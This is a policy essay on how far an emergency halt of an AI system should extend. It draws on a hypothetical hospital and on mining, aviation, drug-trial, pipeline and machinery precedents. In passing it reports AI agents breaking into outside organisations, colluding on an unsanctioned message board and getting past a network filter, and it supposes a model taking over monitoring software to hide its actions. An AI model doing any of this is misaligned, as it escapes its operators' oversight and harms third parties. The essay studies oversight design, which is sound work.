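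The developer is best able to tell which components are independent, but it also loses money when a component stops. Perhaps only the developer knows whether it built the safety classifier from the frontier model, and an official who has to decide that night can't check the answer. A full halt gives the developer a reason to produce evidence quickly, because it earns nothing from the system until it does. If it already had an exemption, it would gain from delay. Scher and colleagues also put the burden of proof on the developer. Under their draft, anyone who trains a model above the limits without authorisation is assumed to be building superintelligence. Even a training run that is below the limits but large enough to need monitoring can't start until American and Chinese inspectors have both approved it in writing.

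Unlike a faulty sensor, an AI system that works against its operators might look for ways around a halt. Barnett and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, suggest identity checks on services that such a system could use to spread or gather resources, including cloud computing, online finance and websites for hiring freelancers. In the hospital, it could use the scheduling tool and the staff accounts in the same way. The chance that a component carries the fault, q in the earlier comparison, would then depend partly on how useful the component was to the system ordered to halt. Monitoring software might be the most useful, because controlling it would let the system hide its actions. If an official exempted the monitoring software for its protective function, the component that most needed to stop could keep running.

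This argument is much weaker once the frontier model has really stopped. A model that isn't running can't use anything, so the remaining danger comes from copies elsewhere and from instructions it left behind, such as those in the log store. But officials may be unsure that they have found every copy, and that doubt is a reason to turn off whatever a copy could use.

A simple rule is also easier to rehearse. The hospital has five components besides the frontier model. If each can stay on or go off, there are 32 possible arrangements after a halt. Staff could practise the one in which everything stops, but they could not realistically practise all 32.

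A full stop would also be easier for inspectors to check. Barnett and colleagues graded how ready various controls are for use. They gave their highest grade, for measures with no technological hurdles, to controls on a whole data centre, such as switches that disable its chips. Software that monitors or restricts particular tasks got the lowest grade, which is for tools without a working prototype. These grades are preliminary estimates, and they matter most when the authority doesn't trust the developer, because a cooperative developer can already switch off one model and leave another running, as Anthropic did in June.

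The treaty draft relies on simple measurements for a related reason. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by their capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict capabilities before training, so they limit computation instead. They also point out that numerical caps in treaties prevent disputes over the meaning of words. A rule that exempted "independent" components would make such disputes likely, because the word has at least three meanings.

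### The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2019, aviation regulators had to choose between disabling one function and grounding a whole aircraft type. The Boeing 737 MAX had a software function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, a false reading triggered it repeatedly until the aircraft crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board.

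At first, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the MAX keep flying and only ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how to cut power to the motor that MCAS used. That December, the agency estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Boeing was still working on new software when Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Flight data indicate that the pilots cut the power, could not move the tail surface enough by hand at that speed, and then restored the power, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, European regulators on 12 March, and the FAA on 13 March. The FAA kept it on the ground until 18 November 2020.

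Pilots could not fly with only MCAS switched off, because the switches that stopped it also disabled the electric controls they needed to undo its effects. On the previous generation of 737s, pilots could turn off the automatic commands and keep the electric controls on their steering columns.

Boeing could have removed MCAS from the software, but it had added MCAS to meet certification rules. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and near a stall they made the controls feel lighter than those rules allowed. The FAA later described the aircraft as stable with or without MCAS, so it might well have flown safely without the system. But regulators had never approved that version, and approving it would have required its own tests.

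The review also found faults outside MCAS. In June 2019, FAA pilots in a simulator discovered that a flight computer failure could push the nose down and that recovery took too long. Boeing also had to separate wires because a short circuit between them could have moved the tail surface. If regulators had stopped only MCAS in March, airlines would have carried passengers for months with both problems unrepaired.

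Boeing's account of MCAS was unreliable. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete function in its certification documents. According to the US House transportation committee's 2020 final report, Boeing employees discussed in 2013 how to present MCAS as part of an older system, because calling it new could lead to more scrutiny and pilot training. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of them, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Whatever these employees intended, an official who asked Boeing in March 2019 which parts of the aircraft were unaffected would have had good reason to doubt the answer.

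The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX took 387 aircraft out of service, and by January 2020 Boeing estimated its own costs at more than $18 billion. The company also stopped building the plane for about four months. The total cost might have been higher if the pandemic had not left airlines with more aircraft than they needed from March 2020.

Even this halt had limits. The FAA let aircraft already in the air complete their flights, and it could permit airlines to move empty ones to storage. Older 737s, which had no MCAS, kept flying. An order to halt a whole system still requires someone to decide what the system includes. In this case, regulators refused to separate one function from the rest of the MAX but treated older 737s as a different system.

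### When stopping is dangerous or comes too late

The grounding was safe because a parked aircraft can't crash and airlines had other aircraft to fly. Many AI systems lack one or both of these advantages. If the hospital had to stop its older model and dose check along with the frontier model, nurses would assess patients and pharmacists would check doses without the tools they rely on. The three-day test of the dose check also looks more harmful if most injuries happen in the first hours, before staff have adjusted.

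Some shutdowns would cause enormous harm. Barnett and colleagues consider it fairly straightforward to stop an AI system that is still confined to data centres. If the system has spread across personal computers, they suggest researching methods such as cutting power to parts of the electrical grid and disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic weapons. Either method would also shut down hospitals that had never used the system.

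The harm caused by a full halt can also delay the decision to order one. Suppose a fault would cause 400 injuries, stopping only the frontier model would cause 4, and stopping everything would cause 40. On these invented figures, a partial halt is worthwhile once the fault is more than 1% likely, but an official who can order only a full halt should wait until it is more than 10% likely. If suspicion builds slowly, that official will order the halt late or not at all.

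The FAA's decision after the Lion Air crash fits this worry, since the agency had a strong warning from its own analysts and still did not ground the aircraft. But the same decision can also count against partial halts. Because the FAA had an easier remedy than grounding, it could feel that it had acted while the aircraft kept flying. Barnett and Scher accept that false alarms could be costly, warn that "humanity loses" if the order comes too late, and leave the right balance as a question for research.

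Supporters of the UK powers answer that ministers would use them only as a last resort. That would limit damaging mistakes but make a late order more likely. Sobel told MPs that the government should also be able to act on "sufficient evidence that things will go wrong". His amendment was narrower, since it applied only after a compromise and only to AI systems already available to users or essential services. It apparently would not have covered a superintelligent system still in training. ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, nevertheless presented the amendment as helpful in that situation, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

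Advance notice would give a hospital time to prepare its fallback. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* provides only for written notice of action that officials have already taken, although Computer Weekly reported that the government would have to give operators as much notice as possible. One reason to keep warnings short is that they could also reach an attacker, or an AI system that reads its operators' messages.

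Drills are a better answer. The amendment would have required data centres to hold regular emergency exercises, and Barnett and Scher also ask whether each data centre has several independent ways to shut down. A drill shows which services fail while staff can still turn them back on. It also makes an earlier order easier to justify. If practice reduced the harm of the full halt from 40 injuries to 10, the official could act at 2.5% instead of 10%. But the exercises in Sobel's text were meant to ensure that a data centre could receive and carry out an order, and the text did not require the hospital to practise a night shift without its AI tools.

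Governments could also reduce how many services a full halt takes down. Scher and colleagues propose that countries keep large groups of AI chips away from other computers, mainly to make inspection easier. A hospital's payroll system would then be unlikely to share a building with a frontier model. Their draft also lets anyone keep a small group of chips, worth up to about $500,000 at 2025 prices, outside the monitored sites. That would probably be more than enough to run a dose check at the hospital.

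MIRI's researchers have a more basic reply to complaints about the downsides of halting, which is that the alternative could be extinction. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up useful AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. Almost no harm from stopping could outweigh extinction unless q were tiny. This is a strong reason to stop a dangerous frontier model and anything it could use, but a poor reason to stop a dose check that has no connection to the model and could not contribute to such a disaster. The treaty draft's exception for medical technology suggests that Scher and colleagues might agree, although the exception covers training models, not using them during an emergency. It would also apply only if the head of the treaty's technical body judged the activity safe, and either the United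 States or China could veto that decision.

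## The case for exempting parts that work independently

The main argument for exempting independent components is that a halt should extend only as far as the danger does. Regulators already apply this principle in industries where mistakes kill people. The principle alone settles little, because someone who wants a full shutdown can accept it and still argue that nobody knows how far the danger extends. A workable rule must also specify who draws the boundary, what each side must prove, and whether an order or an exemption expires. The rules for mines, aircraft, drug trials and pipelines set these terms in four different ways.

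### Mines

A US mine inspector who finds an "imminent danger" can order people out immediately. The Mine Safety and Health Administration's copy of the *Federal Mine Safety & Health Act of 1977* (1977) defines this as any condition that could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously harm someone before anyone can remove it. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 30—Mineral Lands and Mining*, the inspector must determine how much of the mine the danger covers and describe both the danger and the area in writing. The order clears that area, and miners elsewhere can carry on working.

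Sometimes an order covers everything underground. In February 1990, an inspector ordered everyone out from underground at the Golden Eagle Mine, although he had found methane in only one part of it. He had measured a concentration of more than 9.9% behind a row of six ventilation walls. Methane explodes at roughly 5% to 15% in air, and a blast might not have stayed behind the walls. The operator contested the order before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC), which hears such disputes.

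The U.S. Code lets some people stay in a closed area of a mine, including anyone needed to remove the hazard, officials on duty, qualified representatives of the miners, and consultants to any of these. Either the operator or the inspector can judge who is needed to remove the hazard, which gives the operator some discretion over repairs but none over production. In an AI halt, a similar exemption could cover engineers who run the stopped model on an isolated computer to find the fault, and official testers such as those at the UK's AI Security Institute, who lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026.

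The inspector has to find a danger before closing anything, but the order then lasts until an inspector, the commission or a court ends or changes it. An inspector can end it within hours, as happened in a dispute that reached the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit (1974). The operator can ask the commission to review an imminent-danger order, but neither the commission nor the courts can suspend it in the meantime.

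Congress was more lenient about orders that punish violations posing no imminent danger. According to the act's text on GovInfo, the government's publishing site, the commission can suspend most of these orders after a hearing if the applicant shows that it will probably win and that the suspension won't endanger miners. Operators therefore have more chance to argue before work stops when the danger is less urgent.

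An operator's record matters too. If a mine has a pattern of serious violations, the next serious one leads to a withdrawal order for the affected area, with no time to fix the problem first. These orders stop once an inspection of the entire mine finds no serious violations. AI regulators could likewise give less benefit of the doubt to a developer that had misdescribed its components before.

### Aircraft

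Airlines settle most questions about which faults should ground a plane before anything breaks. The federal rule *Inoperative instruments and equipment* (eCFR) generally bars an aircraft from taking off with any broken instrument unless the operator has an approved minimum equipment list, which names the items that may be broken and the conditions for flying without them. According to the FAA, this approach has applied to airline operations since 1953. It is based on the idea that a flight can be safe even when some certified items don't work.

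The FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) explains how an airline gets such a list. The airline drafts its own version of a master list for the aircraft type, which may be stricter than the original but never looser. An FAA inspector then approves it after a full review, which normally takes up to 90 days. The airline therefore has to justify its exemptions in advance, and anything it leaves off the list must work. The list can never include wings or engines, but it can include de-icing equipment for flights that avoid icing conditions, or a landing light on an aircraft that won't fly at night.

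An airline may fly with a broken item only for a limited time. Depending on the item's category, the airline must repair it within 3, 10 or 120 days, not counting the day the fault is discovered, or within a period that the list sets for that item. These deadlines keep temporary exemptions from becoming routine.

The FAA also rejects vague entries. An airline can't write that an item "may be inoperative provided procedures do not require its use", because that leaves the crew to work out what is safe. A halt rule that exempted "independent components" would have the same defect. A usable entry for the hospital might allow the dose check to run for 10 days when the frontier model is off, provided that it takes data only from the pharmacy system and a pharmacist reviews every prescription for a child.

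A regulator can still override such a standing exemption in an emergency. When the FAA discovers an unsafe condition in an aircraft type, it issues an airworthiness directive. If the directive requires an item to work, the airline must repair it even if the approved list would have allowed a delay. An AI regulator could likewise approve the dose check's exemption years in advance and cancel it the day investigators find a fault in the check's training data.

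The lists have weaknesses that would be worse in AI. The FAA approves items one by one, but one failure can change how dangerous another is, and the FAA leaves it to the airline's staff to consider the combination. The dose check might be safe to run without the frontier model but unsafe if the hospital's allergy records are also down. Lists also go out of date. Until the FAA approves a revised list, an airline can't delay repairs to a newly installed item. A developer that changes its components every few weeks would need constant revisions.

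Minimum equipment lists also apply only before take-off. If something breaks in the air, the crew follows emergency checklists. An AI halt order is more like a failure in flight, since the hospital's components will be in use when it arrives. Staff could use a list to see which components to leave on, but they would also need instructions for the changeover, such as what to do with a prescription when its dose check is only half finished.

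### Drug trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop one part of a research programme and let the rest continue. A company that wants to test an unapproved drug on people applies for permission, and one application can cover several studies. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* states that the agency may halt all or some of these studies, which it calls a clinical hold. A partial hold may stop a single study or only part of one.

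FDA's *Administrative Processing of Clinical Holds for Investigational New Drug Applications* (2023) describes how the agency's centre for vaccines, gene therapies and other biological products handles clinical holds. Reviewers first try to resolve the problem with the company, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. The director of the division responsible for the studies then decides whether to impose a hold. The grounds include an unreasonable risk of injury and a lack of the information needed to assess the risk. A company that can't describe its product well enough may therefore have to stop even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

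A company can begin its first study 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects. But once the FDA imposes a hold, the company can't resume until the agency tells it to. The FDA must explain the hold in writing within 30 days, and must reply within 30 days once the company has answered every point. An incomplete answer doesn't start the second 30-day period, so the company has a strong incentive to collect its evidence quickly.

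Partial holds often treat new patients differently from those already taking a drug. In February 2026, the FDA placed one on a study of lorigerlimab, an experimental cancer drug from MacroGenics, which had already paused enrolment. According to the company's announcement, which Quiver Quantitative (2026) republished, no new patients could join, but those in the study could keep taking the drug. The distinction makes sense because losing a treatment may harm people who have begun it, while new patients can be offered something else.

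A regulator could do the same with AI by barring a developer from signing up new hospitals while letting existing ones keep receiving triage advice. This would suit a fault that causes harm slowly or rarely, but it would not protect patients on a ward where the model was already carrying out hidden instructions.

The scope of a hold can depend on a regulator's jurisdiction rather than on the danger. PepGen (2026), a biotechnology company, reported a partial US hold on its FREEDOM2 trial over questions about laboratory and animal studies, while patients in Britain and Canada continued to receive the drug. Regulators may have weighed the same evidence differently, but the drug was no safer in one country than in another. An AI halt could be just as uneven if one country stopped a model that another left running.

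Companies also dispute whether their products are separate. After a hold, Regenxbio, another biotechnology company, objected that "these are separate therapies" (MedCity News, 2026). The company pointed out that more than 30 patients had received one of them, RGX-121, some nearly seven years earlier, and that its safety record had not changed. That record is real evidence, but two therapies with separate names, patients and applications can still share an ingredient or a manufacturing method that causes harm in both. The same question of shared causes applies to the hospital's older triage model.

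### The Colonial Pipeline shutdown

Colonial Pipeline's fuel pipeline might have been safe to leave running during a 2021 cyberattack, but the company could not be sure. The pipeline runs about 5,500 miles from Texas to the New York area and carried close to half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Early on 7 May, a control room employee found a ransom note from hackers who had locked computers on the company's business network. The company shut down the whole pipeline within about an hour. It stayed shut for more than five days, until the evening of 12 May, and deliveries took several more days to return to normal.

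Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of filling stations in the Southeast ran out of fuel. The average US petrol price passed $3 a gallon for the first time since 2014. Colonial also paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the Justice Department later recovered part of it.

Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, told a Senate committee that the company had stopped the pipeline to keep the attack from spreading to the computers that control pumps and valves. Investigators hired by the company found no evidence that the hackers had reached those computers. CNN reported that the company was also concerned that it might not be able to charge customers for fuel while its billing system was down. If Blount's account is complete, Colonial stopped the pipeline because it could not quickly rule out a connection between its business network and the control computers. If CNN's sources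 were right, it also stopped because it needed the business network to charge for fuel, though not to pump it. In either case, better separation or a manual billing procedure might have made the halt much shorter.

In 2022, the federal pipeline safety agency proposed fining Colonial nearly $1 million. It alleged, among other things, that the company had not planned adequately for restarting the pipeline by hand, and that this made the fuel shortage worse.

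The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for pipeline security, responded with emergency directives. Its July 2021 directive and the 2022 revision require operators of critical pipelines to divide their networks into segments so that trouble in one part doesn't spread. The aim is for control systems to keep operating safely when hackers have broken into the business systems, and for business systems to do the same when hackers have broken into the control systems. Operators must also be able to isolate the control systems if a break-in on the business side puts them at risk.

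The operator proposes the boundary and the TSA approves it. Under the 2022 version, the operator must submit a plan that lists the dependencies between the two kinds of system, every outside connection to the control systems, and its network zones. It must then test whether the measures work. The directives expire after about a year unless the TSA renews them, so the agency has to reconsider the requirements regularly.

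The TSA required operators to prepare so that they could safely keep their pipelines open after an attack, but it did not promise that they would be allowed to. For the hospital, equivalent preparation would mean giving the dose check its own server, accounts and data, and keeping a written record of every connection to the frontier model.

### Deployment corrections

O'Brien and colleagues have written the closest equivalent of these rules for AI. They call their measures "deployment corrections", a term the AI Kill Switch Act also uses. A developer can block or approve particular users, limit how often people use the model, disable capabilities, ban certain uses, shut the model down, or combine these measures. For example, it could let most customers keep a model that acts on its own and remove that ability only in high-stakes uses such as hospital care.

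One argument for narrow measures is that developers may act sooner when they have them. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few other products depended on either one by then. They worry that companies will hesitate to withdraw a model that thousands of products use, because customers would suffer and might move to a less careful competitor. A developer that can restrict one group of users or one capability has less reason to wait.

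They illustrate this with an invented company that raises the number of requests users may send per hour. The change makes it practical to build agents that work for long periods without supervision. People use them in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government, and other agents try to steal trade secrets about computer chips. The company restores the original hourly limit, but exempts safety-critical customers on an existing list, such as emergency services and energy companies. It contacts other safety-critical customers to arrange a fallback.

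In the other scenario discussed earlier, the company exempts nobody because attackers could use trusted customers' accounts. The two decisions are consistent because the danger in the first case came from heavy use by people the company could not identify, and an ambulance service with its usual access would add little to it. A list of trusted customers helps only if attackers can't use those customers' access.

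These measures depend on preparation. The company in the first scenario had approved its list before the emergency. O'Brien and colleagues also want developers to include the right to restrict a model in their contracts, so that customers expect it, and to automate some restrictions where a failure could spread faster than people can respond. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that developers need thresholds for each measure and continuous logging and monitoring. Without them, a developer may know how to disable a capability but be unable to tell when it should. None of this helps once a model's weights are public, because anyone with a copy can ignore the restrictions.

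The *AI Assessment Catalog* from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, applies a similar idea to individual AI products. It calls for a way to shut down separate functions within an application as well as the whole application. Considering each function separately can change which components seem independent. The hospital's scheduling tool can't make new plans without the frontier model, but if it also displays existing appointments, that function needs only the appointment book and could stay on.

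### How OpenAI and Anthropic limited their own pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Both companies then paused some of their work without a government order, so they had to decide for themselves which parts to halt.

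Reuters reported OpenAI's first pause, which concerned an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI gave details of later pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Several of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

| Company and date of announcement | What stopped | What fell outside the pause |
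|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 7 August | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls | Work on Astra that met them |
| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks; its largest planned training run, until 28 August | Customers' use of released models |
| Anthropic, 31 August | External cybersecurity tests; higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Lower-risk training environments and customers' use of Claude |
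| OpenAI, by 25 September | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Less capable models |

The companies set different kinds of boundary. OpenAI's August training pause was limited by activity and by model. That kind of limit is fairly easy to check, because a training run is either going or not. Anthropic divided its training environments by risk. This can leave more harmless work running, but someone has to rate each environment, and a dangerous one rated low-risk keeps running. OpenAI's first boundary let teams working on Astra continue if they met the stricter controls, much as an airline can fly a plane with a broken item if it meets the listed conditions.

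OpenAI's September pause began with a single training run. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in that run got past a filter on internet addresses on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. If the Press Trust's account is right, the wider pause was sensible, because other runs may have relied on the same kind of filter and could have failed in the same way.

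The scope of that pause is unclear. Read literally, "inference with tool-use" could include customers who let Astra search the web or run code, but the press described the measure as a pause in training. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

Most paid services kept running during the August pauses. This may be because the danger was in testing, where the known break-ins happened. But a company would prefer to keep its paid services running anyway, and nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic had to approve what the pauses covered. In mining, aviation, medicine and pipelines, an official either decides what a halt covers or approves the decision. The pauses are good evidence that a developer can stop training or testing without shutting down its products, but much weaker evidence that those products were safe to keep running.

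### Whether AI developers know their boundaries

AI developers may have no equivalent of a mine map, an approved aircraft design or a drug trial protocol to show which parts of their systems can affect one another. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. An official who had exempted some of those agents because OpenAI believed they were isolated would have made a serious mistake. Anthropic's misconfigured tests went back to April, about three months before the company disclosed the breaches.

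This objection is strong against exempting whatever a developer describes as independent, but weaker against a rule that puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer. The other industries are often unsure of their boundaries too. The inspector at the Golden Eagle Mine could not know how far an explosion would travel, and Colonial did not know whether hackers had reached its control systems. Regulators respond by widening the halt when information is missing. In aviation, an aircraft cannot fly with a broken item unless that item is on an approved list, and the FDA can stop a trial because a company has not supplied enough information.

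An AI rule could do the same by making segmentation a condition of exemption. A component would qualify if, before the emergency, its operator had given it separate accounts, data and computers, recorded every connection to other components, and run it successfully in a drill with everything else off. Any other component would stop. The hospital's dose check could meet the condition at moderate cost, but the scheduling tool's planning function could not because it can't run without the frontier model.

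The earlier invented figures show how segmentation could change which halt is safer. Stopping only the frontier model led to 4 injuries, stopping everything led to 40, and a fault that nobody stopped led to 400. Suppose that, without segmentation, there is a 20% chance that the fault has reached the other components and would cause the full 400 injuries through them. Leaving them on then leads to 84 injuries on average (4 + 20% of 400), so stopping everything is better. If segmentation cuts the chance to 2%, the average falls to 12, and the partial halt is better. The two halts cause equal harm at a 9% chance.

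The condition would also give operators a reason to separate their systems. Under a rule that stops everything, a hospital that pays for a separate server loses its dose check just as quickly as one that doesn't. If separate systems were exempt, the hospital that paid for one would keep its dose check during a halt. Developers would have a similar reason to build a switch for each capability, which the AI Kill Switch Act would not require.

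Segmentation works better for pipelines than for AI, however, because it closes channels but can't remove a fault that two models share. The hospital's older triage model could pass every drill and still be unsafe. An exemption would therefore have to depend on a component's training history as well as its connections, and lapse when either changes. If the network retrained the dose check on records the frontier model had labelled, last year's approval would no longer be a good reason to leave it on.

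## The case for keeping protective functions running

People who want protective functions to keep running during an AI halt would exempt a component because of the harm it prevents, even if it is closely tied to the part that stops. Nuclear reactors are run on the same reasoning. A reactor's cooling pumps have to push water past its fuel, so they are not independent of it, but operators keep them running after a shutdown because the fuel could otherwise melt.

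Engineers call the goal of a shutdown a safe state, and reaching it often means leaving some equipment running. The rules for machinery, fire pumps and reactors are much more exact about what should stay on than any AI law.

### How machines stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the machine's actuators (the motors and cylinders that move it). Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* describes this as an uncontrolled stop, since nothing steers the machine while it comes to rest. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled halt, then cuts it. A category 2 stop also halts the machine under control but leaves the power on, so a robot arm can hold its position.

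Emergency stops have a separate standard, ISO 13850. An earlier edition, *Safety of machinery* (2006), allows only category 0 and category 1 stops and leaves the choice between them to a risk assessment. In the hospital, a category 0 stop would cut off the frontier model mid-task, while a category 1 stop would give it a few seconds to finish or cancel a change to the appointment book. Those seconds are useful if the model is making ordinary mistakes, but dangerous if it is carrying out an attacker's instructions.

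A category 2 stop resembles a halt in which the developer blocks all users but keeps the model loaded. The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) permits machines to stop with the power on for operational reasons, provided that the stop is monitored and maintained. An AI regulator could set the same condition for a developer that keeps a halted model on standby. The regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, the corrected date given in the *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

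### What an emergency stop leaves on

Some machines need part of their power to stay on during an emergency stop. A surface grinder, for example, may use an electromagnetic table, called a magnetic chuck, to hold a metal part under the grinding wheel. If an emergency stop cuts power to both the chuck and the motor, the part comes loose while the wheel is still spinning, and the wheel can throw it across the room. Leuze, which makes industrial sensors, gives the example of a vertical axis without a brake, which can drop when the compressed air is shut off.

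The current edition of the emergency-stop standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires an emergency stop to override all other operations without impairing protective functions, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. According to a note in the standard, this can mean keeping magnetic chucks or brakes running. That is compatible with the ban on category 2 stops in an emergency. A category 2 stop leaves power on to the actuators, which produce motion, while a chuck only holds things still.

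Under the same standard, a single human action must trigger the stop, and the person who takes it must not have to consider the effects. The designer has already considered them and decided what stays on. This is a good answer to the argument that officials can't sort components in the middle of an emergency, because they wouldn't need to. It is less convincing for AI than for a grinder, because a grinder's designer can list nearly everything that might be happening when someone presses the button, while a hospital can't do that for a model that nurses use in thousands of ways.

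The standard also lets a designer give each button a "span of control", the section of machinery that it stops. But when machines work together, the Machinery Regulation requires that the stop controls be able to stop all related equipment whose continued operation may be dangerous. If a press stops, for example, the conveyor that feeds it may have to stop too. In the hospital, the part of the scheduling tool that writes plans into the appointment book is like the conveyor, because it might keep working through a queue of the model's plans after the model has stopped.

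Operators also need to prepare for a protective function to stop, even if a halt rule exempts it. Under the Machinery Regulation, a power failure must not make a machine drop or eject the piece it holds. A manufacturer can meet this requirement with a chuck that uses permanent magnets, which grip without electricity. Similarly, the hospital's pharmacists need a manual procedure whether or not the dose check is exempt, because the check could crash for an unrelated reason.

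### Fire pumps and reactor cooling

Electrical codes normally protect wiring by requiring a device that switches off a motor if it draws too much current, before anything overheats. The US National Electrical Code makes an exception for fire pumps, which supply a building's sprinklers and hoses. In EC&M's *Article 695 and Fire Pumps* (2016), the electrical trainer Mike Holt explains that the pump must keep running even if this destroys its motor, because a melted motor is a smaller loss than a burnt building. The extra minutes of pumping give people time to get out.

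The code therefore requires the devices that protect the pump's power supply to tolerate currents that would normally shut a motor down. One type must stay closed for at least 10 minutes at three times the motor's full-load current. The code also makes the pump hard to turn off by mistake. The main switch must be lockable in the "on" position and can't share an enclosure with switches for other equipment. A checklist for inspectors, the Los Angeles Department of Building and Safety's *Supplemental Correction Sheet for Electrical Fire Pump System*, includes the option of sealing the switch and recording weekly inspections.

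Even the fire pump's exemption from automatic shutoff has limits. According to IAEI Magazine's *Limited-Service Controllers*, fire pump controllers have protection against short circuits and locked rotors, but not against overload. A motor with a locked rotor has power but can't turn, so it pumps no water, and leaving it on would add a fire risk without protecting anyone. EC&M's *NEC Requirements for Fire Pumps* accordingly says that the pump must run "(almost) no matter what". An AI halt rule could apply the same principle by ending the exemption of a monitor that has stopped detecting anything, however important the monitor's purpose.

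Reactor cooling is a stronger case, because the danger comes from the reactor that has just shut down. Control rods end the chain reaction within seconds, but fragments of split atoms in the fuel are still radioactive and keep giving off heat. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* puts this heat at roughly 7% of the reactor's previous power immediately after shutdown, about 2% within the first hour and 1% within the first day. Touran (2011) gives similar figures of 6–7% at first and less than 1% within a day.

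These small percentages still amount to a lot of heat. A reactor that had been running at 1,000 megawatts would produce 70 megawatts just after shutdown and 10 megawatts one day later. Ten megawatts is enough to boil away about 14 tonnes of cold water every hour. Operators therefore have to keep cooling the fuel long after shutdown. The loss of cooling at Fukushima in 2011 led to meltdowns in reactors that had already shut down.

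When an AI model is halted, the problems it leaves behind, such as half-finished tasks and altered records, are the closest equivalent to a reactor's decay heat. The danger from them should also shrink over time, as staff find and fix them. But a hospital can't calculate how much danger remains, the way a nuclear engineer can estimate how much cooling a reactor will need tomorrow, so its staff have to keep checking.

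### Protective functions in AI systems

A reactor's cooling system protects people from the reactor itself, while a fire pump protects them from a fire that would burn whether or not anyone stopped a machine. The same difference matters when deciding which components to leave running during an AI halt.

| Function | Main danger it guards against | Use once the model has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | People who misuse a model | None, unless another model takes over |
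| Output classifier | Harmful answers from the model | None, unless another model takes over |
| Monitoring of the model's actions | The model | Finding copies and tasks that are still running |
| Logs | The model | Evidence about the fault, and a record of what the fallback does |
| Preserved weights | The model | Letting investigators reproduce the fault |
| Rollback tools | Changes the model made | Restoring altered records |
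| AI for cyber defence | Outside attackers | The same as before the halt |

Functions that guard against the halted model are useful only for a limited time or under particular conditions. Rollback tools, which restore files and settings to an earlier state, are most valuable in the first hours, before staff act on altered records. These functions are also the most likely to carry the fault, because they interact with the model or its output.

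Unlike most protective components, preserved weights protect people without running. Investigators may need them to find out why a model followed hidden instructions and whether its predecessor does the same. But anyone who steals a copy can run the model, so the weights should stay on a disconnected disk except when investigators use them on an isolated computer.

Attackers don't pause when a defender's AI model is halted, and they may attack harder if the halt is public. An AI tool that looks for intruders on a hospital's network therefore remains just as valuable during a halt, and if it doesn't use the halted frontier model, there is usually a good case for leaving it on.

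An exemption is harder to justify when the defensive tool runs on the halted model, because it would keep the suspected model in use. It can still be reasonable if the danger lies in who uses the model. The US government accepted such an exemption in June 2026, when it let defenders of critical infrastructure resume using Mythos 5 early. But choosing trustworthy users does not fix a fault in the model's behaviour. If the model obeys hidden instructions, an attacker could put them in the files a defender asks it to inspect.

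### When the protective part is at fault

The main objection to this view is that the protective part may be the faulty one. Boeing could plausibly have called MCAS protective, since it added the software to the 737 MAX to meet certification rules. An exemption for protective functions might then have kept MCAS on. The suspected fault in the June 2026 halt was also in a protective part, Fable 5's safeguards.

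These two faults call for different responses. Fable 5's safeguards failed to block some requests, and switching them off would have let more through. MCAS acted when it shouldn't have, so leaving it on added a risk to every flight. A protective component that only misses things is often no worse than having no component at all, as long as people know not to rely on it.

That condition can be hard to meet. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision. The AI fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes, so the brake never engages. The driver, who had been trained to use the system, gets no warning of the failure. A driver without automatic braking might have been more careful.

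The label "protective" is also easy to claim. ISO defines a safety function as one whose failure can immediately increase risk. The frontier model's triage advice might qualify under that definition, because nurses who suddenly lose it could send an urgent patient to the back of the queue. A developer could then use the definition to exempt the model that a halt order was meant to stop.

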